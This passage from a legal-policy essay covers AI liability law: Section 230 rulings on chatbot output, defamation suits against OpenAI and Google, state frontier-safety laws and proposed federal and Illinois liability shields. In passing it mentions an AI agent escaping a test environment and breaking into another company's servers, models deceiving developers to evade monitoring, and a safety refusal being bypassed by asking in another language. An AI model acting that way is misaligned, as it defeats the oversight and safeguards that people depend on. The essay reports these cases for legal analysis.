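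Open-weight models are hard to fit into all three sets of laws. A website that distributes weights is a host for the files its users upload, and has safe harbour for them. The Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so an injured person may have to sue whichever business built the model into its product. The AI Act relieves developers of genuinely open models of some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. A problem arises when someone downloads the weights and removes the safety training. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who made the model dangerous has no duties under Article 55. The original developer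 has those duties but cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

Business groups and some politicians object that the EU already has too many such laws. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness (2024) counted about 100 laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. The three laws do overlap. OpenAI will soon have to assess, for the Commission, both ChatGPT's effects on public security under the Digital Services Act and its models' systemic risks under the AI Act. Recital 118 of the AI Act reduces the duplication by presuming that a model built into a designated search engine or platform meets the corresponding AI Act duties, unless it poses significant risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Weapons and loss of control seem to be such risks, so the presumption may save OpenAI little more than some work on elections.

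Product liability burdens small firms more than the rules for AI models or platforms do. Hardly any small company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, since the computing alone costs tens of millions of euros, and the Digital Services Act exempts small firms from many platform duties. Product liability law has no such exemption. A start-up that builds a health chatbot on OpenAI's model is the manufacturer of the finished product and owes Bina full compensation, even if the fault lies in the model, which it could not inspect. It can try to recover the money from OpenAI afterwards if its contract allows this and it can afford the lawyers. The directive allows a small firm that supplies software as a component to agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer will not reclaim damages from it, but gives no similar protection to a small firm that buys a component from a large company.

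## The United States: Section 230 and machine-written output

Section 230 protects American platforms more fully than Indian or EU law protects theirs, without requiring them to remove anything in return. Like the EU's exemptions, it covers only information that somebody else provided. Since 2024, some trial judges have let lawsuits proceed where a company's own AI tool allegedly wrote part of the unlawful text. As of December 2026, no appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers such text.

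### The text and the test

In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Moderating could therefore increase a service's legal risk, and Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act the next year to remove that risk. Under subsection (c)(1), no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider".

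Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Two parties can therefore be providers of the same text, and a company that is one of them has no immunity for it. This definition avoids the circular reasoning in *IndiaMART v. OpenAI*, which arose because India's Act makes originator and intermediary mutually exclusive.

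The word "development" caused more difficulty, because nearly every website does something to its users' posts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, addressed this in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The flat-sharing site made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then matched people by their answers, allegedly in breach of housing discrimination law. The court denied the site immunity for those questions but protected it for what users wrote in an open comments box. Under the court's test, a service develops content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A site that corrects the spelling of a defamatory post keeps its immunity, but a site that deletes "not" from "he did not steal the artwork" loses it, because the edit created the libel.

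### From quotation to free composition

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, applied this test to language models and concluded that immunity would depend on how each system works. They describe a spectrum from a search engine, which retrieves, to a "creative engine", which composes. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that Dr Rao lost her licence, and a user asks a chatbot about her.

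If the chatbot only quotes the article, the company is probably immune, because the newspaper supplied the falsehood. But Henderson and colleagues describe a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical website's list of things *not* to do. They think courts would be less inclined to grant immunity in that case because, although the website wrote every word, the system presented its warnings as advice.

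Courts have generally protected search engines from liability for snippets, the short extracts under each result. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man complained that a Google snippet had placed his name beside words about indecency with a child, which came from a different case on the same page. The Sixth Circuit held Google immune. That ruling is hard to reconcile with the seizure example, since in both the harm came from how software cut up someone else's text.

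Section 230 protection is less certain for a summary in the chatbot's own words. If the summary accurately repeats the newspaper's mistake, the company has a respectable argument that it added nothing to what makes the statement defamatory. The company would probably not be protected for the same summary in India, where protection under the IT Act depends on who produced the particular record. If the chatbot adds that Dr Rao was also fined for fraud, the company provided that accusation. Henderson and colleagues note that linking to a source may make matters worse, because readers will think the source supports the invented claim.

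When a tool rewrites a user's advertisement, the user supplies the message and the software changes how it is expressed. Under *Roommates.com*, the tool's provider should lose Section 230 immunity if the software adds a false promise, but not if it only changes the font. The lawsuits against Meta concern this kind of tool.

When a model composes freely, there is no underlying article. An early version of ChatGPT generated a claim that Lemley, who co-wrote the paper, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, perhaps because he writes about them. Henderson and colleagues think such output is unlikely to be immune. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion in 2023, during argument in a Supreme Court case about YouTube's recommendations. He said that AI "generates poetry" and so goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", echoing the statute's list of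 what protected software may do. A company could cite "digest" in defence of summaries, but the list only defines which services can claim immunity, and those services must still show that the information came from somebody else.

Henderson and colleagues also point out that Section 230 could discourage safer training. Paying contractors to write example answers is often the safer way to train a chatbot, but it makes the developer look more like the author of what the chatbot writes. A developer that relies on users' ratings instead looks more like a platform, but malicious users can then corrupt the model. This would be a serious objection to using Section 230 for chatbots if the text they compose freely were likely to get immunity, but it isn't.

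Section 230 probably protects a website that distributes open-weight models from liability for files that others upload, but it may not protect the developer from liability for what the model writes. It is also unclear whether a model running offline on a laptop is an "interactive computer service", since the definition refers to multiple users accessing a server.

### The argument for immunity

The fullest early case for protecting chatbots was Jess Miers's 2023 Techdirt article, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. Miers, who then worked for a technology trade group, argued that ChatGPT writes nothing until a user prompts it, that its answers derive from other people's text, and that courts had already protected snippets and autocomplete. On this view, a prompt box resembles the open comments box in *Roommates.com*.

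Miers conceded in the comments under her post that the claim about other people's text is the weaker half of the argument. A fabricated accusation may appear nowhere in the training data. *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026) gives the example of Wolf River Electric, a solar company that is suing Google. The company alleges that Google's AI Overview falsely said Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company, and cited pages that contained no such claim. Baughman represents another claimant against Google and so has an interest in the point, but it is a good one. Human authors also learn their words from others, but they are still responsible for any libel they write.

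Miers considered the user's prompt a better basis for immunity. As in India, that argument is much weaker when someone like Bina asks an innocent question.

A further difficulty in Bina's case is that Dr Rao would have nobody to sue if the company were immune for its chatbot's invention. When a platform is immune for Arun's post, she can at least try to sue Arun. The law professor Eugene Volokh made this objection in 2023, and I find it decisive for defamation, because Section 230 moves responsibility from the platform to the speaker and so presupposes that there is another speaker.

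Miers also argued on policy grounds that small developers could not afford to defend a lawsuit over every bad answer, and that companies might stop building guardrails if guardrails did not protect them. The first worry is real, but the second applies less well to AI developers than to platforms. Prodigy lost protection because it moderated, whereas a company that already counts as the author of its chatbot's answers has no such protection to lose by filtering them. A good filter also means fewer harmful answers to be sued over.

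By 2026 Miers, now a law professor, had changed her mind about the existing statute. She said in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) that chatbot providers are "at least partial 'creators'" of the output and so fall outside Section 230. But she still thought it hard to justify liability where a user deliberately defeats reasonable safeguards, and she expected that generative AI would eventually need its own immunity. Others had wanted Congress to extend Section 230 to AI-generated content, including the Washington think tank ITIF, whose *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023) called for the change to prevent a flood of lawsuits.

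### Four rulings from northern California

The main rulings so far come from one federal trial court, the Northern District of California. In each, the company asked the judge to dismiss the case before either side had presented evidence. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so none of these rulings establishes what Meta's or X's software did.

| Case | Date | Alleged use of AI or algorithms | Result under Section 230 |
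|---|---|---|---|
| *Forrest v. Meta* | June 2024 | Changing the look of scam advertisements | No early dismissal |
| *Ryan v. X* | December 2024 | Moderating users' content | X protected |
| *Bouck v. Meta* | 24 March 2026 | Writing text and making images for scam advertisements | No early dismissal |
| *Suddeth v. Meta* | 24 March 2026 | Choosing who saw scam advertisements | Most claims barred |

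Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, sued Meta after scammers used his likeness to promote fake cryptocurrency investments on Facebook. He alleged that Meta's tools determined what the finished advertisements looked like, and the judge found a factual dispute about Meta's part in creating them. In *Ryan*, by contrast, X had used AI to moderate content. The court knew of no authority for denying a platform immunity for doing so, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). This follows from the test, since a platform does not write a post by deciding whether to remove it.

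*Bouck* went further than *Forrest* because the complaint alleged that Meta's AI had written some of the lies. Scammers had advertised investment groups on Facebook and Instagram, moved people who clicked on the ads into WhatsApp chats, and persuaded them to buy nearly worthless shares in a Chinese company. Meta's advertising tool Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to rewrite text and alter images. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg relied partly on a test by a Reuters journalist, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces from the opinion. The journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about making 10% a week. The tool returned that line along with new ones, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system".

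Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such words without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". According to *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a service may structure what users provide but may not create the information itself. This reasoning is persuasive for the invented promise, which was a new falsehood. It is less persuasive for tools that only choose a layout, which *Forrest* and parts of *Bouck* also counted against Meta. A better layout may bring a fraud more victims, but it does not make the advertisement more false.

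On the same day, Judge Seeborg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed most of *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) under Section 230. The claimants were financial advisers whose names and photographs scammers had used in similar advertisements. They complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, but not that Meta had helped to write them. The judge called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation", because the scammers alone had chosen to lie. He dismissed the remaining claims for other reasons and allowed the advisers to amend their complaint. Both cases involved Meta and much the same kind of fraud, but the claimants made different allegations about what Meta's software had done.

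If an AI tool's embellishment of a scammer's own idea can be the company's creation, a chatbot's answer to an innocent question is more clearly so. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 has little application to anything new a model writes.

The *Bouck* claimants nevertheless lost in June, because a 1998 federal statute bars most class actions brought under state law over false statements connected with buying securities. To escape Section 230, the claimants had argued that Meta helped to make the false statements. Seeborg held that this turned their case into one about Meta's own misstatements, which the 1998 statute covers. If those statements had not influenced the purchases, the claims would have failed anyway. In July another judge dismissed two similar suits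 on the same ground. The statute applies only to securities, so it would not have helped Meta if its tool had embellished an advertisement for a fake cancer cure.

### Appeals courts and recommendation algorithms

Appeals courts have mostly considered algorithms that recommend other people's posts. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit denied TikTok immunity for recommending a video of a dangerous "challenge" to a child, reasoning that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression. In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit took the opposite view and protected Meta against claims that Facebook's recommendations had contributed to the Myanmar genocide, though Daily Journal's *9th Circuit judges question scope of Section 230 protections* (2026) reports that the judges were uneasy about the law's breadth. A court that protects recommendations could still deny immunity to chatbots on the ground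 that their output, unlike a recommended video, has no other author.

A procedural ruling may delay an answer on whether Section 230 covers AI output. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit", according to MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). A company that raises this defence early and loses must usually go through the rest of the case before it can appeal. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that services of every size will face longer and costlier lawsuits over their users' speech. The cost could ruin a small forum, and it means that many disputes about AI output will settle before they reach an appeals court.

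### Why chatbot companies often leave it out

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, did not plead Section 230 when Megan Garcia sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Pete Furlong, who worked on the case against the company, took the omission as a sign that such companies doubt the defence. Google also did not rely on Section 230 when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss a defamation suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. It argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damage, publication to others or the required state of mind.

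The weakness of the defence is probably the main reason, but not the only one. Section 230 is an affirmative defence, so the company must prove that it applies. A claimant can often avoid early dismissal by pointing to a factual dispute about who created the content. A company that lost the argument would also give every later claimant a ruling to cite.

A Section 230 defence is also hard to combine with free speech arguments. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. Arguing as well that the output was somebody else's information would have been awkward, though lawyers do plead inconsistent defences. A company could still try Section 230 later, particularly over an answer that closely follows a web page.

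### What a claimant must prove without it

As in India, losing the exemption only removes a defence, and the claimant must still prove the claim. Mark Walters, a radio host, failed to do so when he sued OpenAI in Georgia. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it wrongly reported that Walters stood accused of embezzling money. In May 2025 the court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial. It found that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the answer as fact, given OpenAI's warnings and the circumstances, and that the journalist had not believed it. It also found that Walters had produced no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

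The result is sensible when the reader was a sceptical journalist who quickly found the mistake, but it should not mean that a general warning excuses every accusation a chatbot makes. A patient who reads that Dr Rao sold prescriptions may choose another doctor and never tell her why.

Starbuck has got further. In 2025 Google's AI products allegedly produced false claims that he had committed sexual assault, joined the Capitol riot and shot a man in the leg. Because Starbuck is a public figure, he must prove "actual malice", which means that the people responsible at Google, not the company in the abstract or its software, knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He says he warned Google repeatedly, including in two letters to its legal department, before its products gave the answers he is suing over.

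On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams let *Starbuck v. Google LLC* proceed (Adams 2026). She distinguished *Walters* because that court had ruled after seeing evidence, whereas Delaware courts ask at the outset only whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed. She therefore accepted for now an allegation that Google's AI had output a statement that it had given falsehoods about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. That figure may well be false too, since a chatbot does not ordinarily have access to records of other people's conversations. The warnings are better evidence. If Starbuck can show that the right people at Google read them and did nothing, a complaint to a chatbot company would have some of the effect that notice has on a European host.

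Garcia's case was about product liability, so it did not depend on whether anyone had published a falsehood. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The judge also allowed product claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in its conversations. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death.

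Causation is hard to prove in claims like Garcia's, especially when another person commits the harm. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument does not depend on Section 230.

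### Bills to exclude AI or repeal the immunity

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed a service's immunity when the conduct behind a claim involved the service using or providing generative AI. Nolan reports that an objection from Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, already thought that it does not cover what ChatGPT writes, although courts give little weight to legislators' later views of their own laws.

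For an ordinary chatbot answer, the bill would have confirmed the likely outcome, but its wording was too broad for posts that mix human and machine writing. If Arun had written a libel himself and used a social network's AI tool to fix the grammar, the network might have lost protection for the whole post, even though the tool had added nothing defamatory. The material-contribution test handles that case better.

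Other senators want to abolish the immunity. A bill that Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced in December 2025 would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, to force Congress to negotiate a replacement. It does not appear to have passed, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Repeal would have little effect on companies that offer only a chatbot, which seldom rely on Section 230. It would affect forums and social networks far more, though some claims against them would still fail because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* explains, the First Amendment may independently protect decisions to host or restrict speech.

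### An immunity without conditions

If Arun posted his accusation on an American forum, Dr Rao's letter would not affect the forum's immunity. A federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. AOL* (1997) that a service stays immune even after it learns of a defamatory post. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), California's Supreme Court held that a judge could not order Yelp to remove reviews, even though a lower court had found them defamatory in a case against their author. Section 230 requires providers to tell new customers about parental controls, but their immunity does not depend on doing so.

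An American official therefore cannot threaten a platform's immunity as MeitY threatened X's over Grok. Section 230 has no due-diligence rules that an official could add to, and it requires no compliance officer whom an official could address. The president can press for a change in the law but cannot withdraw its protection from one company. In 2020, President Trump ordered officials to seek a narrower reading of Section 230 after Twitter attached fact-checks to his posts. No binding rule followed, and President Biden revoked the order the next year.

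This protects speech from the informal pressure that critics fear in India. It also prevents the government from using a platform's safe harbour to obtain changes to an AI model, as MeitY tried to do with xAI. Officials need a separate law with its own penalty, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the Act. Copyright is the main exception to the American pattern, since a 1998 statute gives hosts a safe harbour that they can lose by ignoring infringement notices. Even there, the copyright owner sues, and no ministry can add conditions.

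Extending Section 230 to chatbots could also defeat both ordinary injury claims and state legislation that makes developers liable for their models' output, because the statute overrides inconsistent state law. The immunity has no conditions, so developers would not have to test a model or secure its weights to receive it. American legislators who want to make protection conditional on such precautions have had to draft new liability protections.

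## The United States: safety laws and liability shields for frontier developers

California and New York have passed safety laws for companies that train frontier models. Both states enforce these laws with fines and offer no immunity for complying, so a developer's duties do not depend on whether a court would call it a platform or a publisher. Proposals in Illinois and Washington would instead give developers their own safe harbour, two of them on the condition that developers publish safety information. None of the proposals appears to have become law by December 2026.

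### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" because it relies on requiring developers to publish information.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that December, after the legislature agreed to amend it. She objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law.

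| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Safety framework | They must publish one and follow it | The same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
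| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

The figure for New York's penalty comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so the 400-billion-parameter model from the European example would not count as a frontier model in California. Its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion fragments of text, rather than 15 trillion, to exceed the California threshold. The revenue test leaves another gap, because a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing avoids the heaviest duties however capable its model is.

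SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they test for such risks, decide whether to release a model and protect its weights.

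However, the developer chooses its own danger thresholds. California's attorney general can fine it for breaking its framework but not for setting weak thresholds, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise as little as the statute allows.

The incident-reporting rule is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over the model, counts only if someone dies or is injured. California may never receive a report if an agent escapes a test environment and breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

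According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), New York has more room to tighten its law because a new state office can write rules under it. But the legislature dropped the strongest provision of its June 2025 version, a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither state's law now includes a power to stop a release.

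Illinois's legislature has since passed a similar bill, SB 315, which also requires yearly outside audits. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the bill gives injured people no right to sue. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that amendments requested by Anthropic and others clarified that it creates no civil liability.

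People injured by a model can still bring ordinary negligence and product liability claims. The safety laws may help them, because a developer's published framework is evidence of what it knew and promised. Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that develop or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

### Two federal bills

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, meanwhile circulated its own draft among members of Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The two texts have similar aims but would give the government very different powers.

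The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. This would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The evaluator would report at least every six months and cover models the company uses only internally. It would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to judge than whether the company followed its own framework, which is all the bill's yearly audits of somewhat smaller developers would examine.

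Anthropic's draft also requires outside evaluators, but they would only have to register with the Commerce Department. They could certify themselves, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The worry is realistic because the developer would choose and pay its evaluator. Developers would also choose and pay their evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, but an evaluator could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe.

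The bills differ most over stopping a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the secretary renewed it. Anyone who violated an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

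Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. The danger would also have to threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The judge would owe the department no deference and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

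Anthropic has a reasonable case for involving a judge. India demanded permission for "unreliable" models days after a chatbot embarrassed its prime minister, and an American official could misuse an emergency power in the same way. The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons, but except on constitutional grounds, it bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one follows. For several weeks, a developer's only other recourse is the department's own hearing. Yet a full court case may be too slow if a developer is about to publish a model's weights, since they can't be recalled once published. A short suspension that lapses unless a judge approves it would meet both concerns better than either bill does.

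Both bills would override state rules that make developers disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside evaluation or report incidents, but not child-safety laws. They would therefore displace the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the wording on state law "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

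Representative Scott Peters, who supports the FRONTIER Act, prefers uniform standards to a patchwork of fifty state laws, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and lacks a channel for whistleblowers. But the bill improves on California's reporting rule, because a developer would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt.

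The FRONTIER Act gives developers no immunity from lawsuits, but it protects their evaluators. If a catastrophe followed an assessment, victims could sue a licensed evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few firms might risk approving a frontier model. Victims could still sue the developer, because the bill preserves generally applicable state law.

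LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before a House committee in September 2026. That month, sources told Semafor that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing the only bill with a real chance of passing before 2027.

### Illinois's shield for disasters

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would exempt developers from liability for "critical harms", which are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To count as critical, the harm must come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that the model materially helped someone create or use, or from conduct by the model itself, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

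The developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on its test results alongside the model. It would lose the exemption if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it was merely careless. The exemption would apply only to the most severe harms. If a developer's negligence helped someone use its model to kill 99 people and injure nobody else, the families could sue the developer, but they could not if 100 people died.

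The conditions are weaker than they appear. The bill requires only a "high-level summary" of the developer's procedures, allows redactions, and does not require any official to judge whether the tests are adequate. A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by accepting the EU's code of practice or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. The federal agreement would bring real outside scrutiny, but it is optional.

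PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes OpenAI's support for the bill as a shift from opposing restrictive bills to promoting one that critics find unusually permissive. The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

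### The RISE Act and the White House proposal

Senator Cynthia Lummis's proposed *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would give developers immunity for mistakes by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use for their clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card describing its system's training data, test results and limits. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, including hidden prompts and its guidance to human raters. It could withhold trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

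Suppose Dr Rao practises in Ohio and asks a chatbot for a child's dose of a medicine. It recommends ten times the safe amount, and she prescribes it without checking. If the developer had met the conditions, the child's parents could sue Dr Rao but not the developer. If Bina had asked the chatbot directly about her own child, the developer would have no immunity, because no professional was involved.

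A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or engaged in wilful misconduct. It would also lose protection if it failed to update its documents within 30 days of a new version or the discovery of a serious new fault, but only if that failure caused the harm. Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors and no later action.

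The Trump administration has proposed a shield with no conditions. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from punishing developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The framework is nonbinding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

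The proposal's reach depends on the meaning of "penalize", which the White House does not define. The word clearly covers fines, so the proposal might invalidate Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, though the state could argue that the ban punishes companies for offering the tools, not for what users do with them. If "penalize" also covers damages, the proposal could block the lawsuit over the shooting at Florida State University. The proposal would not help a developer whose own agent escaped and damaged a hospital's computers, because no third party would have broken the law.

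### Removing a post and publishing a plan

The three developer shields differ from India's section 79 in what they cover as well as in what they demand.

| | Section 79 | SB 3444 | RISE Act | White House proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it exempts | Other people's content | Mass casualties and damage of $1 billion or more | Errors in a professional's work for clients | State penalties for other people's unlawful use of a model |
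| What the company must do | Stay neutral, observe due diligence, remove content on notice | Publish a protocol and a report, and follow the protocol before release | Publish documents and keep them current | Nothing |
| Who checks | A court, if someone sues | A court, after a disaster | A court, after an injury | Nobody |
| How the company loses it | Ignoring a valid notice, neglecting due diligence or aiding the unlawful act | Causing the harm recklessly or intentionally, or breaking the publication conditions | Recklessness, wilful misconduct or an outdated document that causes harm | It has no conditions to break |

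When a court orders a forum to delete Arun's post, anyone can check whether the forum has complied, and deletion limits the harm to Dr Rao. The drawback is that forums also face pressure to delete lawful posts.

A safety plan does not suppress anyone's speech, and it can address dangers that a removal notice cannot, such as stolen weights or help with a pathogen. But publishing a plan does not by itself make anyone safer. Suppose a developer promises to test whether its model will help make a pathogen, asks it fifty questions in English, and releases it after it refuses them all. Someone then gets that help by asking in another language and kills 200 people. A careful developer would probably have tested other languages, and the victims' families could argue this under ordinary negligence law. Under SB 3444, they would have to prove that the omission was reckless, and the developer could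 reply that it had followed its protocol exactly.

A developer can also decide how demanding its own plan is, whereas a forum does not write the court order it must obey. SB 3444 would therefore strengthen the incentive, already present in SB 53, to promise little, because a developer with a vague protocol would be less likely to lose its immunity than one that promised thorough tests and missed some of them.

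### Whether the exchange is worth it

Supporters argue that developers need predictable rules. A general-purpose model can answer questions about medicine, tax and bridge design, and its developer cannot supervise each use. Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill presents uncertainty about liability as an obstacle to using AI in the professions. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) stresses that the bill requires disclosure and offers no "blanket immunity". The White House makes a related argument about investment, warning that conflicting state laws would hurt American competitiveness.

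The RISE Act has the strongest case. A doctor can check a dose, has a duty to do so and usually carries insurance, so the patient still has someone to sue. The public would also learn how developers instruct their models, which companies often keep secret. But the bill goes too far in protecting a developer that could have foreseen an error and carelessly failed to fix it. Dr Rao might have to pay for an error she could have caught, even though only the developer could fix it.

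SB 3444 offers the public much less in return. California already requires large developers to publish similar information without giving them immunity, and SB 3444 would accept compliance with another state's similar framework in place of its own. A company could therefore receive the Illinois liability shield for publishing what California already requires. The investment argument is also weak here, because the bill covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or over $100 million in computing, and these developers are better placed than most to buy insurance.

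Critics' most serious objection is that victims may have no one else from whom they can recover damages. When section 79 protects a forum, Dr Rao can still sue Arun. After an attack with a biological weapon, the attacker may be dead or penniless, and after a crime by an autonomous agent there may be no other defendant. Liability may already deter a developer too little when the damage exceeds what it can pay, but SB 3444 would also stop victims from recovering the part it could afford.

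Congress responded to a similar demand from the nuclear industry with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited reactor operators' liability but required them to carry insurance. A later amendment also required them to pay into a shared fund after a major accident. An AI liability shield designed the same way would cap a developer's losses and still leave money for the injured. SB 3444, the RISE Act and the White House framework do not require developers to insure themselves or pay into a fund.

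## Testing safe-harbour law against the risks of frontier models

Safe-harbour law reduces harm by getting a host to delete an unlawful post once it receives notice. Some harms from frontier models suit this remedy, such as a fake nude photograph on a social network, but others involve no post at all. Five questions help to tell them apart:

- Did a third party supply the harmful content?
- Can notice reach the company before the harm happens?
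- Is there anything for the company to remove?
- Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply? (The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should generally make that party pay.)
- Would losing an immunity change what the developer does?

The table answers them for five harms, each with a case from 2026.

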